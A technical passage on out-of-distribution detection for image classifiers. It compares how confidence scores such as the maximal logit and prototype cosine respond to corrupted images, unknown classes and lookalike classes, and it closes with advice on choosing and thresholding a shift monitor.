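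They demonstrated this for features by training a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. They then tried to detect dogs as out-of-distribution using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the feature vector z lies from the nearest class mean and gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network had not learned features that distinguish cats from dogs because it didn't need them to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

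Dogs do resemble cats, at least more than they resemble trucks. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the high confidence that classifiers often give to new categories that are very similar to known ones. A score with this problem is a poor detector but may still be a fair measure of resemblance. However, when the features overlap almost completely, a dog counts as about as close to the training cats as another cat does, and few people would accept that as a description of the images.

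Li and colleagues also asked how much of this problem a better score could solve. For each pairing of four ImageNet-trained networks with three OOD datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate in-distribution from OOD features using labelled examples of both. No practical detector has such examples. On difficult datasets the oracle still made errors on held-out images, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. Even with the largest network they tested, a DINOv2 model with far broader training, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%.

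"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear oracle might do better and earlier layers might contain information that z lacks. But when inputs have the same features z, no function of z can distinguish them, including the maximal logit and the prototype cosine.

Even when z contains the relevant information, a score has to weight it properly. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few combinations that best separated a particular OOD dataset from the in-distribution data, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. No one set of combinations suited every dataset, however, and those that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. How similar two images are therefore depends on which features are compared.

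The evidence on logits bears more directly on recognisability. Human annotators have given more than one valid label to some ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet photographs, even though both come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained only on automobiles and trucks was as confident when it labelled dogs as trucks as when it labelled real trucks, although dogs were outside its training distribution.

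Confidence can also be a misleading measure of covariate shift, because developers choose architectures and training images to keep predictions stable when an image is shifted, blurred or noisy. The better they succeed, the less confidence should change as severity increases. Stable confidence on increasingly blurred images may therefore mean that the classifier copes well with blur, even if it has never been trained on a blurred image.

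### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis gives a more specific explanation: the maximal logit falls mainly because familiar features are missing, while new ones have little effect. Under this hypothesis, each feature detects some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and a logit adds up the activations of the features that matter for its class. An object of an unknown class contains fewer of the patterns that count toward any known class, so all the logits stay low. The small feature norms that Vaze and colleagues relied on are consistent with this hypothesis.

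Corruption can remove familiar features without adding a new object. Blurring a dog's fur weakens the fur feature much as replacing the dog with an unknown animal would. In tests, when the main object in photographs of known classes was blurred out, the maximal logit could hardly separate those photographs from photographs of unknown classes. The hypothesis also predicts the opposite error. The maximal logit should stay high when an unknown machine stands next to a clearly visible dog, because the dog supplies all the familiar features.

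In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) found that detectors based on familiarity consistently miss anomalies made up of new features that the pretrained network captures poorly. Adding a measure of which parts of the image the network's features leave unexplained reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

The prototype cosine can respond to some new features. Suppose one class has the prototype (4, 4, 0) and the weight vector (1, 1, 0), with no bias, and another class uses the third feature.

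| Image | Features | Logit | Prototype cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (4, 4, 0) | 8 | 1.00 |
| Familiar feature missing | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.71 |
| Unexpected feature added | (4, 4, 6) | 8 | 0.69 |

The unexpected feature doesn't change the class's logit, because its weight is zero, but it lowers the cosine about as much as the missing feature does. The cosine responds to the unexpected pattern only because the network already has a feature for it. A pattern that activates no feature would leave both scores unchanged.

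Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, build a detector on a similar observation, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. Each class has many weights near zero because the corresponding features matter only to other classes. These weights prevent irrelevant features from disturbing the classification of known images, but they also suppress signs that an image shows something unknown. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore use the features both before and after the weights act on them:

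1. Find the predicted class and multiply each feature by that class's weight for it. Adding up these products and the bias would give the logit.
2. Join the original features and the products into one long vector.
3. Compute its cosine similarity to the average of such vectors over the class's correctly classified training images, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply this by the maximal logit, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

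Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate COSTARR with one ImageNet class and a large transformer network called Hiera-H. The average logit was 8.96 for 40 images of the class and 8.14, only 9% lower, for unknown images that the network assigned to the class. The average COSTARR score was 43% lower for the unknown images (0.369 versus 0.647). The example favours COSTARR because they chose the unknown images that had received the most confident predictions, so their full benchmark is a fairer comparison.

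One of their ablations uses only the original features and picks the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity, which is practically the maximal prototype cosine. The table compares it with the maximal logit on NINCO, a dataset designed to exclude ImageNet's classes. A method scores higher on the metric when it accepts known images with the right label and rejects unknown ones.

| Network | Maximal logit | Cosine to class means | COSTARR |
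|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

The cosine accounts for most of COSTARR's advantage over the maximal logit in all three networks, which supports the idea that the full feature vector contains information about unfamiliarity that the logit discards. But the test concerns new classes, so it doesn't show that the cosine measures how far a blurred image of a dog has moved from the training images. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret COSTARR as an estimate of the probability that an image belongs to a known class and that the predicted class is correct, rather than as a pure measure of similarity. If corruption causes a misclassification, COSTARR compares the image with the wrong class's mean, so the error itself tends to lower the score.

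### Grading images by distance from ImageNet

Testing the similarity explanation requires a measure of each image's distance from the training data that doesn't depend on the score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that measures how far each image lies from ImageNet's 1,000-class training set. They used this distance instead of drawing a boundary between in-distribution and OOD images, a problem they compare to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

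Their images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. They split each CLIP feature vector into a semantic half, for what the image shows, and a covariate half, for how it looks. They learned this split from text captions. In each training step, they compared a caption with one that named a different class and another that named a different style, and adjusted the split so that changing the class affected only the semantic half and changing the style affected only the covariate half. Because CLIP places matching texts and images close together, they could apply the same split to images.

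For each half, Long and colleagues measured the distance from an image to its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet, which is less sensitive to chance matches than the distance to the nearest. They divided each of the two distances into eight levels, giving 64 combinations. A second set of generated images, in 51 styles such as paper cut-outs and stained glass, covers larger changes in appearance than the photographs do.

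They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. These did not include the maximal logit or the prototype cosine, but three of them are closely related methods. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of distance.

| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
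| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |

All three detectors performed better as semantic distance increased. But as covariate distance increased, meaning that the ImageNet-21K images looked less like ImageNet's, the detectors became worse at distinguishing the two sets. If confidence fell with every kind of distance, the AUROC should have risen. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes in appearance interfere with the features that would reveal an unfamiliar class.

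On generated images with more extreme styles, the two feature-based detectors did respond to covariate distance, while softmax scores hardly changed. This is what we would expect if feature distances partly measure similarity to the training data and softmax mainly measures recognisability. This evidence is only suggestive, because generated images also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to style.

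Applying these levels to ImageNet-C would be risky. When Long and colleagues classified images using only the semantic half, accuracy fell from 67% on clean ImageNet to 43% on ImageNet-C. Corruption therefore disturbs the half meant to represent content, so a very noisy image of a dog might count as semantically distant even though it still shows a dog.

### Unusual training images and averages

A prototype is the average of a class's image features, and it may not resemble any of those images. Suppose half the training images of a class have features (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). The prototype is (5, 5), so every training image has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. A new image with features (6, 6) has a cosine of 1.00 with the prototype but only 0.71 with any training image. Under the prototype cosine, the new image would count as more typical of the class than every image used to compute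 the prototype.

Classes that are split unevenly have a similar problem. If 5% of the photographs of cows were taken on beaches and the rest on grass, the beach photographs contribute only 5% of the average, so they may score low even though the network was trained on them. According to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a classifier that relies on incidental cues such as the background can also give low confidence to an image of a familiar class that lacks the usual cue, and high confidence to an unfamiliar object that has it.

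Changing the training data would test the similarity explanation more directly, though not conclusively. Developers could train one copy of a network on sharp images and another on both sharp and blurred ones. If a score measures similarity to the training data, it should not drop on blurred images in the second copy. But training on blurred images also makes them easier to recognise, so a high score there could reflect either similarity or ease of recognition.

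In a more extreme case, suppose the developers blur half the training images until no trace of the class remains, but keep the labels. The blurred images are then as much a part of the training distribution as the sharp ones. On images without class information, the usual loss is lowest for the optimal constant solution, which gives every class equal probability if the classes are equally common. A well-trained network would therefore have almost the lowest possible softmax confidence on half of its training distribution.

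That result rules out softmax confidence as a general measure of similarity to the training data. It is weaker evidence against the maximal logit, which can be high even when the probabilities are evenly spread. The prototype cosine may or may not measure similarity, depending on where the network places images it cannot classify.

### Separating similarity from recognisability

For images that already exist, a practical control is to measure both quantities without using the classifier under test:

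1. Encode the training images and the test images with an independent encoder, a network that learned from other data or without the classifier's labels. Following Long and colleagues, record each test image's distance to its tenth-nearest training image.
2. Estimate recognisability as the average probability that several other classifiers give the correct label, or as the share of people who choose it.
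3. Compare images of nearly equal recognisability and check whether the score still falls with distance. Then compare images at nearly equal distances and check whether it falls with recognisability.

If there are too few images for such comparisons, a partial correlation gives a rough answer. With S for the score, D for distance and R for recognisability, the correlation between S and D after allowing for R is

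(r_SD − r_SR r_DR) / √((1 − r_SR²)(1 − r_DR²))

Suppose the score has a correlation of −0.70 with distance and 0.80 with recognisability, while distance and recognisability have a correlation of −0.85 with each other. Controlling for recognisability, the partial correlation between the score and distance is only −0.06. Controlling for distance, the partial correlation between the score and recognisability is still 0.54. An engineer who looked only at the −0.70 would wrongly conclude that the score mainly tracks distance. Partial correlation assumes roughly linear relationships, and if the estimate of recognisability is noisy, some of its effect will be attributed to distance.

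The measured distance between images depends on the encoder. CLIP's accuracy falls from 70% on clean ImageNet to 44% on ImageNet-C, so its distances on corrupted images may partly reflect how poorly it recognises them. An encoder trained on blurred images as well as sharp ones may place the two close together. It therefore makes sense to repeat the analysis with several encoders, and with a classifier trained to distinguish training images from test images.

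The purpose of the measurement also determines which differences should count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of breed frequency would rate a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, and that rating is useless to someone who wants to detect other species.

Specially chosen images can make the two explanations predict opposite results, as in the table.

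| Test images | If the score measures similarity | If the score measures recognisability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with the main object removed | Stays fairly high | Falls |
| Clear drawings that other classifiers label correctly | Falls | Stays high |
| Images blurred beyond recognition, for a network trained on such images | Stays high | Falls |

In these tests, covering a dog with a grey square makes it unrecognisable but also adds an object that no training image contains, so the score should fall under either explanation. Replacing the dog with the surrounding grass keeps the photograph much closer to the training data. The independent encoder can then be used to confirm that the edited image still has close neighbours in the training set.

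## Where the scores fail to identify out-of-distribution images

Noise can lower the maximal logit of a dog photograph to a level typical of animals absent from training. An unknown animal that looks like a dog may also score high. Both problems are easy to miss on ordinary benchmarks, which usually compare clean images of known classes with clean images of very different classes.

### Corrupted known objects and clean unknown ones

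*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tests covariate shift and semantic shift separately with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, for covariate shift. The images for semantic shift are photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, split into an easy and a hard group by how closely they resemble the known classes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing each set from clean ImageNet images.

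| Test images | Shift | Softmax probability | Maximal logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Covariate | 64.63 | 67.92 |
| ImageNet-R | Covariate | 80.53 | 86.71 |
| Unknown classes, easy | Semantic | 80.16 | 80.28 |
| Unknown classes, hard | Semantic | 75.01 | 75.05 |

The maximal logit is better at separating clean photographs from drawings and sculptures of known objects than from photographs of unknown objects. Replacing softmax with the maximal logit also helps almost only with covariate shift, adding 3.3 points on ImageNet-C and 6.2 on ImageNet-R but about a tenth of a point or less on unknown classes. An engineer who switched to catch new objects would mostly get more alarms about known objects with an unusual appearance.

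These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the score separates shifted images of known classes from clean images of unknown ones. If the scores in every group have normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A_unknown) − Φ⁻¹(A_shifted))

Here A_unknown and A_shifted are the AUROCs of the two groups against clean images, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. For ImageNet-C, the estimate is 0.65 against the easy unknown classes and 0.58 against the hard ones. For ImageNet-R, it is 0.40 and 0.33, so a drawing of a known object would usually score lower than a photograph of an unknown one. The ImageNet-C estimates are probably less reliable than the ImageNet-R ones, because ImageNet-C mixes mild and severe corruptions, so its scores must vary more than those of clean images. At severity 5 alone, known objects might well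 score below unknown ones too.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the maximal prototype cosine. Both kinds of shift can turn a feature vector away from the prototypes, so the same confusion is likely with this score.

The simplest way to notice the problem is to compute the AUROC between two groups of validation images, corrupted images of known classes and clean images of unknown classes. Activations in earlier layers may help explain a low score. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the largest activation at four depths of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The six remaining CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same early activations as the known classes and differed only in later layers. Photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) differed strongly from the known classes in early layers and less in later ones. It is therefore plausible that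 a low score with ordinary early activations suggests a new class, while one with unusual early activations suggests a change in appearance. However, the comparison covers whole datasets, so it doesn't establish how often this diagnosis would be right about a single image.

### Whether a corrupted image should raise an alarm

Whether this confusion counts as an error depends on what the detector is meant to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes full-spectrum evaluation as testing for semantic shift while allowing the covariates to vary, so a detector loses AUROC whenever it scores a photo of a dog in fog lower than one of an unknown animal.

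When a detector must accept corrupted images as well as clean ones, its AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two groups, weighted by their share of the images. Suppose half of the known images are clean and half come from ImageNet-C. Against the hard unknown classes, the maximal logit has a measured AUROC of 0.75 on the clean half and an estimated 0.58 on the corrupted half, so its full-spectrum AUROC would be about 0.67.

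In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduce LogitGap, a score that subtracts the average of the other logits, or of only the next-largest few, from the largest. It relies on the tendency of unknown images to have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. The paper uses both conventions for what counts as OOD. It defines an image as OOD if its true label lies outside the known classes, but one of its tests treats ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) and ImageNet-Sketch as OOD, although all three show ImageNet classes. They justify this test by noting that CLIP loses accuracy on such images after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

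This test used CLIP adapted to ImageNet with only one or four photographs per class. With one photograph per class and the ID-Like adaptation method, adding LogitGap raised the AUROC on ImageNet-R from 75.51 to 77.28. The paper counts this as an improvement, but in a full-spectrum test it would be a worse result, because drawings of known objects score below ordinary photographs more often.

The disagreement also affects how to interpret Liang and colleagues' result on training data. When they used four photographs per class instead of one, ID-Like's average AUROC over the three datasets fell from 79.82 to 74.73. They suggest that the adapted network generalises strongly and so becomes overconfident about images it assigns to the wrong known class. But to the extent that it assigns sketches to the right class, higher confidence in them is a desirable effect of more training.

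The scores' results on new classes don't have this ambiguity. ImageNet-OOD, the dataset from the 2023 paper that describes failure detection, contains classes absent from ImageNet. Using CLIP without fine-tuning, the maximal logit had an AUROC of 78.67 on this dataset, compared with 78.33 for softmax and 80.27 for the better version of LogitGap. Its FPR95 was 75.85%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts about three quarters of the images from new classes.

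A hypothetical example shows how much the convention matters. A classifier receives 100 corrupted images of known classes, of which it labels 60 correctly, and 100 clean images of unknown classes. The detector flags 40 of the corrupted images, including 30 of the 40 that the classifier mislabels, and 50 of the images of unknown classes.

| Convention | Images that should raise an alarm | Share caught | False alarms |
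|---|---|---|---|
| Any shift is OOD | 200 | 45% | 0 |
| Only unknown classes are OOD (full-spectrum) | 100 | 50% | 40 |
| Any mislabelled image (failure detection) | 140 | 57% | 10 |

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a measure close to the last row, called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts an image as a success if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector rejects it and it is a mislabelled image from the shifted set. The final figure is the share of images that are successes, averaged over thresholds. Softmax scored 0.661 and the maximal logit 0.658. The maximal logit's clear lead on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R disappears once rejecting a correctly labelled image counts as a failure.

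The failure-detection convention seems the most sensible choice for a system that acts on the predicted label, since a correct label is useful even when the image is foggy. It is less suitable where the alarm should trigger maintenance, because a dirty lens needs cleaning even if the classifier still labels images correctly.

### Corruption of known and unknown images together

Fog can obscure unknown objects as well as known ones, so Lee and colleagues tested whether the detector could separate known images from unknown ones when both were corrupted. They used each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. The table gives their results for the maximal logit, averaged over five OOD datasets and, for the corrupted images, also over the 15 corruptions.

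| Network and known classes | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF, ImageNet | 86.43 | 75.67 | 37.05% | 68.77% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.06 | 64.15 | 79.71% | 88.02% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 84.54 | 60.65 | 60.27% | 87.58% |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 89.52 | 67.73 | 42.11% | 81.90% |

Corruption lowered the maximal logit's AUROC by 11 to 24 points. On ImageNet, AUROC under corruption ranged from 83.76 for iNaturalist to 63.51 for ImageNet-O, a set of unknown objects that researchers selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. With the WideResNet, AUROC fell by 13 points even though the network was trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image to make a network more robust.

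The FPR95 figures on corrupted images also overstate how well the scores would work in practice. They assume a threshold that accepts 95% of the corrupted known images, which an operator can't set before a corruption such as fog occurs. A threshold set on clean data would reject many more of these known images.

Methods that compare test images with stored information about the training set did much worse on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues say their AUROC drops to around 0.5. The average over the 11 such methods in their results is 0.505, but the individual figures range from 0.26 to 0.74.

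| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal logit | 86.43 | 75.67 | 77.06 | 64.15 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.87 | 37.77 | 81.16 | 65.35 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 80.57 | 26.25 | 69.98 | 59.21 |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 87.60 | 30.28 | 75.61 | 62.86 |

An AUROC of 26.25 is much worse than guessing. When a corrupted known image was paired with a corrupted unknown one, the unknown image was scored as closer to the training data about three quarters of the time. On CIFAR-100, however, the same methods performed about as well as the maximal logit. Using training statistics therefore does not always cause this failure, and the difference between the two benchmarks remains unexplained.

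Class prototypes are training statistics too. Lee and colleagues did not test the maximal prototype cosine, but a small example shows how a corruption could reverse its ranking of known and unknown images. Suppose a network has two features and one known class with the prototype (4, 4). A known image has features (4, 4) and an unknown one has (6, 2). A corruption then adds 4 to the second feature of every image.

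| Image | Clean features | Cosine | Corrupted features | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (4, 4) | 1.00 | (4, 8) | 0.95 |
| Unknown | (6, 2) | 0.89 | (6, 6) | 1.00 |

The corruption has moved the known image away from the prototype and the unknown image onto it. The two images still differ by the same amounts as before, two units more of the first feature and two fewer of the second. The features therefore still contain the information needed to tell the images apart, and the score fails only because the prototype has not moved with them.

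Lee and colleagues found something similar in real networks. When they averaged the features of the known images and those of the unknown images under a given corruption, the line through the two averages separated the groups well. Nobody knows in advance where that line will lie, so their method, DART, estimates it from the stream of test images:

1. Divide the first batch into probably known and probably unknown images by softmax confidence, with a threshold that an algorithm sets from the scores themselves. Average the features of each group.
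2. Score every image in the next batch by its distance to the two averages, divide the batch again by that score, and drop images that lie far from both groups.
3. Move the two averages part of the way towards the new group averages, and continue with the next batch.

DART does this at several layers and averages the scores, because different corruptions damage different layers. In one comparison, Gaussian noise reduced the separation mainly in late layers and defocus blur mainly in early ones. DART also regularly checks whether the two averages have swapped, and without that check it failed badly under shot noise.

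On corrupted ImageNet, DART reached an average AUROC of 89.05, compared with 75.67 for the maximal logit. But its AUROC was only 66.63 on corrupted ImageNet-O and 68.08 when unknown images from all five datasets appeared together. In the main tests, half of the images in every batch were unknown, a far larger share than most cameras will capture. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% are unknown, provided that it starts from a stable estimate.

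An operator can check for this failure before deployment by applying the same corruptions to the known and unknown validation images. During deployment, the typical sign is a fall in scores across the whole stream at once, as when fog lowers the scores of nearly all frames. A single unknown object lowers the scores of only the frames that contain it.

### Different shifts with the same score distribution

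Even the full distribution of scores may not be enough to tell whether or how the images have shifted. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduces the DISC method, proves this for any score that a computer can calculate from an image. The proof assumes only that, over some range of score values that occurs with positive probability, the images that share a value are not all identical. Under that condition, there are two distributions of images, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ from each other and from the original distribution P, yet all three produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

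The proof constructs them as follows:

1. Take the images that share a score value and divide them into two groups, A and B, each with positive probability.
2. To build Q₁, multiply the probability of group A by a number λ between 0 and 1 and leave group B alone. To build Q₂, do the reverse.
3. Rescale both groups so that their combined probability is the same as before. Each score value is now exactly as common as it was under P.

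In this example λ is one third, and the two groups are dogs in fog and dogs partly hidden behind something.

| Images | Score | P | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dogs | 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Dogs in fog | 5 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Partly hidden dogs | 5 | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Under all three distributions, 60% of images score 10 and 40% score 5. An alarm based on the score therefore goes off as often under Q₁ and Q₂ as it does falsely under P. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the score distributions are identical. An operator who saw only the histogram of scores would miss both the increase in obstructions under Q₁ and the increase in fog under Q₂.

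The proposition proves that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that real-world fog and new classes are among them. The proof applies not only to a single score but also to any list of measurements that can have the same values for different images, including the list DISC uses. Adding measurements can therefore make the problem rarer but can't remove it.

Experiments are therefore needed to show how often real shifts overlap. The paper tests a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of OOD image: images with slight adversarial changes, mirror images, images with a fifth of their area blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. With several detectors, including the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, the histogram for each kind shifted away from that of the clean images, but the five histograms overlapped heavily. Mirror images and adversarial images were closest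 to the clean ones, and butterflies and digits were further away.

These failures affect how accurately a small neural network classifies the kind of shift from the scores alone, as the table shows. With five equally common kinds, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Information available | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal logit | 42.5% | 23.0% |
| All the baseline scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
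| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the maximal logit detected shifts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but identified the kind of shift less than half the time. Combining the ordinary scores worked almost as well on this dataset as DISC, which adds noise to an image at several strengths, uses a generative model to remove it, and measures in several ways how the result differs from the original. DISC had a clear advantage only on ImageNet.

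The ImageNet figures call for caution because the experiment shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels before giving them to a ResNet-50 and used ImageNet-C images of no fixed severity. The maximal logit had an AUROC of only 0.516 on ImageNet-C in this experiment, compared with 0.679 in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The poor quality of the in-distribution images may account for much of the difference.

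Looking at images with similar scores can reveal this kind of failure. If images from one narrow band of scores include foggy dogs, hidden dogs and unknown animals, the score can't distinguish them, whatever its AUROC. A second measurement is useful only if it differs between images in the same band.

### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, apart from a black line across its hind wings. ImageNet has a class for the monarch but not for the viceroy. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers, and every one labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

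Their benchmark grades unknown classes by difficulty. The candidates come from ImageNet-21K, after Galil and colleagues had removed the known classes, broader or narrower versions of them (such as "bear", because "brown bear" is a known class), and objects that usually appear together with a known one. For each classifier and each confidence score, they then proceeded as follows:

1. Take 200 images of every unknown class, and keep 50 of them for the final test.
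2. Compute the classifier's average confidence on the other 150. The higher the average, the harder the class is to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Choose 11 groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10), and measure the AUROC of each against the ImageNet validation images.

Galil and colleagues call these levels "severity", and a higher level means that the unknown classes are harder for this particular classifier and score to detect. The levels don't measure corruption, as ImageNet-C severity does, because all the images are ordinary photographs. Confidence rises with the level by construction, whereas it usually falls as ImageNet-C severity increases.

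For the same reason, AUROC has to fall from level 0 to level 10, since classes are assigned to levels using the score itself. The size of the fall is still informative. With softmax confidence, detection at level 10 was close to chance for the 525 classifiers. A classifier can therefore have a good average AUROC and still hardly ever detect a thousand of the unknown classes.

Difficulty also depended heavily on the classifier. Most of the unknown classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one of the 525 classifiers. The viceroy was one of the few exceptions, ranking among the hardest classes for most or all of them. Nearly all of these classifiers share the ImageNet training set, so they should agree much more if the score measured how far a class lies from that set. The score seems to depend at least as much on which features each network has learned.

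When Galil and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark for the maximal logit, most classifiers detected unknown classes worse with it than with softmax. A minority improved substantially, especially vision transformers. One of these, ViT-L/32-384, improved by 10.6% and gave the best result of any combination of classifier and score in the study.

Galil and colleagues also tested a score similar to the maximal prototype cosine. CLIP can classify an image by the cosine similarity between the image's features and the text embedding of each class name, and the highest similarity serves as the confidence. The best version of CLIP had a higher average AUROC over all levels than 96% of the other models, but its advantage shrank as the unknown classes became harder to detect, and at level 10 it was below the median. They suspect that the class names are the cause, since "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy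 butterfly" share a word. Prototypes computed from images would avoid that problem, although two species that look almost the same should have very similar image features too.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports average scores that show the same effect on fixed datasets. The paper uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the energy score, a smoothed version of the maximal logit.

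| Images | Mean energy score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 17.16 | 4.38 |
| SSB-Hard (unknown classes close to ImageNet's) | 14.02 | 3.25 |
| NINCO (unknown classes close to ImageNet's) | 13.14 | 2.55 |
| Textures | 11.47 | 2.75 |
| iNaturalist | 11.39 | 1.77 |

If these scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.89 against iNaturalist but only 0.72 against SSB-Hard. The average score falls as the classes become less similar to ImageNet's, but the scores of ordinary ImageNet photographs vary so much that many are below the SSB-Hard average.

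Users can't detect this failure from the scores, because the affected images score like normal ones. Detecting it requires a validation set of classes that closely resemble the known ones, ideally those most likely to appear in practice. For example, a system that identifies edible mushrooms needs to be tested on their poisonous lookalikes, because a high AUROC against pictures of furniture doesn't measure how well the scores identify those lookalikes.

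### Altered images and reversed scores

The maximal logit and the maximal prototype cosine both change smoothly with the pixels almost everywhere, so someone with access to the network can calculate small changes to an image that raise either score. In the DISC experiments, adversarial images scored relatively close to clean ones, even though the changes weren't designed to keep the scores high. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an image is in-distribution if someone has a reason to deceive the classifier.

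A score can also be consistently wrong in one direction even when the images were not designed to fool it. In the DISC experiments on ImageNet, the maximal logit had an AUROC of 0.154 against CIFAR-10, so a random CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a random ImageNet photograph about 85% of the time. This may be because the ImageNet photographs were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking removes detail that the ResNet-50 relies on, while most CIFAR-10 images show one large object that remains recognisable at low resolution.

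Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC of 0.154 to 0.846, but it would also lower the same network's AUROC against handwritten digits from 0.810 to 0.190, so neither sign works for both datasets. The mean AUROC over the five OOD datasets was about 0.51, which is close to chance and hides the fact that the score was strongly informative about two of them, in opposite directions.

The usual direction of the scores rests on the assumption that unfamiliar images activate a network's features less strongly. Guglielmo and Masana checked this by sorting each image's features from strongest to weakest and averaging the sorted lists. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the strongest features of OOD images were weaker than those of known images. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were stronger on every OOD dataset, so the assumption can fail for a widely used network. Strong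 features alone don't reverse a score, however, because the energy score still ranked the datasets in the usual order for the ResNet-50. The clearest sign of a reversed score is an AUROC well below 0.5 on labelled validation data, which should prompt a check of the image size and preprocessing before any change to the threshold.

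## Choosing and using a score to monitor shift

A low score on a blurred dog is a correct alarm for the technician who looks after the camera and a false one for a colleague waiting for unknown objects. Anyone setting up a monitor should therefore settle the purpose of the alarm before choosing a score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether the alarm concerns image quality, accuracy or unknown classes, and who will act on it.
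2. Run the classifier on clean images from the place where it will work, and record the scores and predicted classes. None of these images should come from the training set, whose features often cluster more tightly around the prototypes. A threshold based on training images would make ordinary new images look unusual.
3. Compare several scores on examples of the problem that the alarm should catch.
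4. Decide whether to judge single images or batches.
5. Set the threshold from the clean scores, at a false-alarm rate that people can handle.
6. Test the finished alarm on corruptions and classes that played no part in steps 3 to 5.

### Alarms for errors and alarms for unknown classes

When a classifier mislabels a known object, an alarm for accuracy should go off and an alarm for unknown classes should stay silent. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how well 21 detectors work as each kind of alarm, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for three of the detectors. GRAM uses higher-order statistics of the features from many layers.

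| Detector | Correctly labelled vs mislabelled | Correctly labelled vs OOD | Mislabelled vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

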